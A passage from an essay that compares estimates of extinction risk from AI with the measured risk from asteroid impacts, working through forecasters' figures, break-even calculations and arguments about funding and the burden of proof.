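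so even the record 3.1% was slightly less threatening than the background. An asteroid 10 km across with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting in fifty years would score about +0.1. The highest score so far is 1.10, according to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*. It belongs to Apophis, a 335-meter asteroid that briefly had a 2.7% chance of hitting in 2029 and that later observations also cleared.

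The score's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the background rate. Farnocchia's 2025 presentation gives the average interval between impacts of 2024 YR4's size as about 5,000 years, rather than the 150 years used in the score. With the lower rate, the peak score would have been +1.3, meaning a risk about twenty times the background. Farnocchia also used the interval to estimate how often a 1% warning should occur. If 1% forecasts are well calibrated, one in a hundred ends in an impact, so an impact every 5,000 years implies a 1% warning about every fifty years, provided that astronomers detect the asteroids beforehand.

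Chesley and colleagues deliberately set the background at the long-run average risk rather than the risk from undiscovered asteroids, which is a poor fixed standard because it shrinks as surveys find more of them. Surveys have now found 95% of the asteroids above 1 km, so a newly discovered one that scored 0 would be about twenty times as threatening as all the undiscovered ones combined.

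## What the comparison with asteroids shows

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten from AI that doesn't share human goals and about one in a million from asteroids and comets. By his estimates, the risk from AI is about 100,000 times as large.

The table converts this and other estimates to the fifty years from 2026 to 2076. The lowest is Fodor's 0.0005% for AI by 2120, which Hadshar lists. The table multiplies Freitas-Groff's averages by a 66% chance of arrival, which somewhat overstates the result because a late arrival leaves less time for extinction within the fifty years.

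| Estimate | Chance over fifty years | Multiple of the asteroid figure |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets (Ord) | 0.00005% | 1 |
| AI (Fodor) | 0.00025% | 5 |
| AI (Freitas-Groff's lower average) | 0.02% | 400 |
| AI (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.21% | 4,200 |
| AI (AI experts, 2022) | 2.1% | 42,000 |
| AI (Freitas-Groff's upper average) | 2.6% | 53,000 |
| AI (Ord) | 5% | 100,000 |

Most rows compare one person's view of AI with another person's view of asteroids, and people differ in how willing they are to give very small probabilities. The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because the same superforecasters also estimated the chance of extinction from natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids and volcanoes.

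| Deadline | Natural causes | AI | AI divided by natural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0004% | 0.0001% | 0.25 |
| 2050 | 0.0014% | 0.03% | 21 |
| 2100 | 0.0043% | 0.38% | 88 |

For the years up to 2030, they estimated the risk from natural hazards to be four times the risk from AI. Their estimate of the natural risk stays close to 0.00005% a year throughout, as it should for hazards that don't change, while their estimate of the AI risk rises steeply.

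Nearly all the disagreement between Ord and the superforecasters is about AI. They are close on natural causes (0.01% per century for Ord) and on nuclear war (0.1% for Ord, 0.074% by 2100 for the superforecasters). But Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at only five times. Ord's broader definition of the disaster explains some of this difference. Hadshar's remark that they agree on the ratios between risks is therefore only partly right.

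### How sure a skeptic has to be

AI is the smaller risk only if its chance of arriving, multiplied by the chance of extinction given arrival, is below the asteroid figure. With a 66% chance of arrival, the conditional extinction probability would have to be below

$$\frac{1/2{,}000{,}000}{0.66} \approx \frac{1}{1.3 \text{ million}}$$

The next table shows how this break-even point changes with other inputs. The 15% is roughly what Davidson's method gives for 2076, and the last column uses the earlier asteroid estimate of one in a billion per year.

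| Chance of arrival by 2076 | Break-even if asteroid risk is 1 in 2 million | Break-even if asteroid risk is 1 in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 13 million |
| 15% | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Doubting that superhuman AI will arrive is therefore not enough to conclude that it poses less risk of extinction than asteroids do. Someone who gives it a 1% chance of arriving must also put the chance of extinction if it arrives below 1 in 20,000. The median superforecaster put that chance at 1 in 100.

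Suppose a skeptic is 99.9% sure that superhuman AI cannot cause extinction. To rank AI below asteroids as an extinction risk, she must also believe that, if she is wrong, the chance that AI will cause extinction is below about 0.08%. If she puts that chance at 5% instead, she can allow only a 1 in 66,000 chance that she is wrong.

A few people do give numbers low enough to make asteroids the larger risk. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's premises imply about a 1 in 3 million chance of catastrophe if superhuman AI arrives. The college graduates who answered in odds also put the chance of extinction by AI below Ord's figure for asteroids, though their answers had been hundreds of thousands of times higher when they gave percentages.

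However, a risk can exceed that from asteroids and still be very small. If the chance of extinction by AI over fifty years were 1 in 100,000, it would be twenty times the asteroid risk but lower than the superforecasters' figure of about 1 in 37,000 for extinction from natural causes. The break-even calculation is a good reply to someone who says the risk from AI is too small to think about, but it can't show that the risk is anywhere near 1%.

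### Measured and judged probabilities

One objection to the comparison is that astronomers count asteroids and craters, while forecasters of AI extinction mostly consult their own judgment. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor exempt asteroid impacts from their criticism of extinction forecasts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen and estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because the system is purely physical, whereas the risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern AI.

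The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Harford describes, is trying something similar for AI. In it, AI systems forecast disasters that AI might cause, from ones that kill a thousand people to ones that kill a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters can be observed, and people may learn something from them about the larger ones. So far, the forecast chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The forecast chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2050 is 8.5%.

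Extrapolating from small disasters to extinction is harder for AI than for asteroids. A large asteroid is much like a small one with more energy, but a superhuman AI might fail in ways that a chatbot never could. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend, and that a trend would describe only current AI.

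*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post, argues that more data won't solve the problem. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable way of interpreting the evidence leads to about the same number. Asteroid risk qualifies because each new measurement of an orbit moves everyone's estimate towards the same number. But another year without an AI catastrophe fits both the view that superhuman AI will kill everyone and the view that it will be harmless, since neither implies that a catastrophe should have happened by now. News can even push the two sides further apart. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, a pessimist may conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, while an optimist may conclude that the discovery will prompt governments to regulate it.

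This fairly describes much of the current debate, but the post goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not resolve the disagreement. If a pessimist gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving the first decade of superhuman AI, and an optimist puts it near 100%, ten years of survival would favor the optimist's view by about ten to one. But this evidence can arrive only after the danger has begun.

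Researchers can collect evidence before then. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the tournament's 2030 questions to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. The results would at least help show whose judgment to trust.

The asteroid figure also depends partly on judgment, because nobody has measured how large an impact would have to be to kill everyone.

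### What a rough number can support

An estimate too rough to trust on its own can still support a ranking if the gap between the risks is large. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. These answers differ by a factor of about fifty, which is too much to establish the size of the risk. But even 0.25% is about 3,000 times Ord's estimate of the asteroid risk over the same period. The ranking is less secure among the superforecasters, because the lowest quarter gave numbers too close to zero to see on a graph.

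Rough numbers are much less useful for close comparisons. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 is only five times as high for AI as for nuclear war, so a fairly modest error could reverse the order. Such numbers are also too rough to show whether the world should spend ten times or a thousand times as much on AI safety as on asteroids.

### How much a mistake could matter

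The estimates also differ in how much higher they could be if the reasoning behind them is wrong. For asteroids, the fossil record limits this. There have been five mass extinctions in about 540 million years. If an impact had caused every one of them, and each would have killed all humans, the risk over fifty years would be

$$50 \times \frac{5}{540 \text{ million}} \approx \frac{1}{2.2 \text{ million}}$$

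This is almost the same as Ord's figure, although the calculation uses neither telescope surveys nor craters.

Humans might also die out in a disaster too small to count as a mass extinction, so a more cautious limit is useful. A typical mammal species has about a 0.005% chance of dying out in fifty years from all causes together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the asteroid estimate is badly wrong, and that in that case impacts are as dangerous to us as everything that kills mammal species. The overall risk is then

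$$0.99 \times 0.00005\% + 0.01 \times 0.005\% \approx 0.0001\%$$

or one in a million, twice the original figure.

Suppose someone has an equally careful argument that the risk from AI is also 1 in 2 million, with the same 1% chance of being badly wrong. If the argument fails, a forecaster might fall back on an estimate of 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.01%, or 200 times the argument's figure. The two arguments are equally reliable in this example, but people and other mammals have lived with asteroids throughout their history and have no such experience with superhuman AI.

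ÓhÉigeartaigh separates threats from outside, such as asteroids, from those that humans create, and the fossil record can limit only the threats from outside.

### Dividing the money

Anyone allocating money has good reason to discount estimates as soft as those for AI risk. A fund that compares many risks and chooses the one with the highest estimate will often choose one whose estimate is too high, and guesses are more likely than measurements to be far off. But the discount should be applied only once, and a forecaster who says 0.2% after allowing for her own tendency to exaggerate has already applied it. The superforecasters' figure for AI is also 4,200 times the asteroid figure, so the discount would have to be very large to rank asteroids above AI.

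What matters for spending is how much risk the money removes. With 8 billion people alive, eliminating a 1 in 2 million risk of extinction by asteroid would save 4,000 lives on average. Reducing the superforecasters' 0.21% risk from AI by just a thousandth of itself would save about 17,000. (Asteroid surveys have other benefits, because they also find objects that could destroy a city.)

NASA can count the asteroids its surveys have found, but nobody can measure how much an AI safety project has reduced the risk of extinction. Claims that a project will work therefore deserve the most skepticism. Hadshar points out that if nothing can be done about AI risk, its size is irrelevant to how people should spend their money. When the tournament's participants divided the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, so they presumably thought research could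 help.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be and wanted more people to think seriously about the question. Even Tsimerman believes that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians can, especially in the short term. A very uncertain estimate of the risk is enough reason to pay for research, but an expensive policy also needs evidence that it would reduce the risk.

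### The asteroid in public argument

In an online forum around 2010, a skeptic asked why anyone should donate to prevent an AI catastrophe without the kind of calculations and references that exist for asteroids. Others replied that asteroids are an unusually easy case, because their orbits are predictable and the Moon's craters provide a record of past impacts. Engineered diseases are harder to assess, and machine intelligence harder still. One added that evidence about AI as good as that for asteroids wouldn't exist until it was too late to use it.

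The skeptic was right that a danger people have demonstrated deserves more confidence than one they have only argued for. But the lack of calculations for AI isn't evidence that it is safe if such calculations would be impossible whether or not it was dangerous.

By 2023 people who worried about AI were using the comparison themselves. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He expected humanity to rush to deflect it. But he said that half of AI researchers had given AI odds that bad, and that the main responses were denial, mockery and resignation.

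Tegmark, a physicist, took his title from a film in which politicians and celebrities ignore an approaching object. He matched common replies to warnings about AI with things people might say about an asteroid heading for Earth, such as that it won't hit for a long time or that talking about it distracts from more pressing problems. The comparison works well against the second reply. If an asteroid might kill everyone in twenty years, few people would refuse to discuss it because climate change is also serious.

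The comparison works less well as a claim about evidence. Astronomers who gave an asteroid a 10% chance of impact would have calculated that figure from observations others could check. Within months, they would probably have raised it sharply or ruled out an impact, as they did with 2024 YR4. Many of the AI researchers who answer surveys have barely considered the question. Their answers in the 2023 survey also covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

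*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This argument doesn't require very accurate probability estimates. Hospitals already follow the same principle when they investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing one heart attack. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present harms. He thinks the principle puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

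Price uses commercial aviation to give a rough idea of how low the risk should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk of a serious accident is around 1 in 10 million per flight, which he suggests as a crude upper limit for a technology that could kill everyone. The median superforecaster's estimate of a 1% chance of extinction if AGI arrives is 100,000 times as high. But it is unclear what length of time should be compared with one flight. An asteroid risk of 1 in 2 million over fifty years exceeds the limit, but the risk for a single year is well below it.

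One objection Price answers is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that engineers had no large trials to draw on either before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. People who can't avoid a decision have to use the estimates they have.

The other objection is that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. This won't persuade a critic who thinks those probabilities are baseless. His stronger argument is that we should listen to people with relevant expertise, which rules out most invented disasters.

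His principle is also more convincing as a reason to investigate a danger than as a reason to stop a technology. An investigation that finds nothing wastes some money and time, but if a government halts AI development unnecessarily, people may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. Their view is compatible with his principle, because weak evidence can justify research into whether AI might kill everyone even though a ban that could do such harm needs better evidence.

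### A danger that people build

Forecasting an asteroid's path doesn't change it, unless the forecast leads someone to deflect the asteroid. But people decide whether to build superhuman AI, how quickly, and with what precautions, and forecasts can affect those decisions. If a 20% estimate of the risk of extinction led governments to require much safer systems, the risk might fall to 2%. Humanity's survival would then be poor evidence that the original estimate was wrong.

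Anyone forecasting AI therefore has to predict what people will do, or state what they are assuming about it. Tegmark's asteroid is already on its way, so the comparison makes superhuman AI seem more inevitable than it is. Developers could prevent the danger without inventing anything new, by not building the system. In another way the problem is harder than deflecting an asteroid, because one country can launch a spacecraft by itself but can't stop every other country from building AI.

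Unlike an asteroid impact, superhuman AI is something many people want. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will eventually die without an enormous advance in medicine. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the interests of people who already exist. Yudkowsky replied with a mocking parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality", in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they believe it will let them live forever.

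The surgery comparison accounts for the possible benefits, which the ordinary asteroid comparison leaves out. A dying patient might reasonably accept a 5% risk of death on the operating table, but would gain nothing by accepting a 5% risk of being hit by an asteroid. So even if AI is thousands of times as likely as an asteroid to kill everyone, it doesn't follow that nobody should build it. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, whereas a few companies and governments could accept the risk of superhuman AI on behalf of 8 billion people, many of whom are young and healthy and would rather wait until it is safer.
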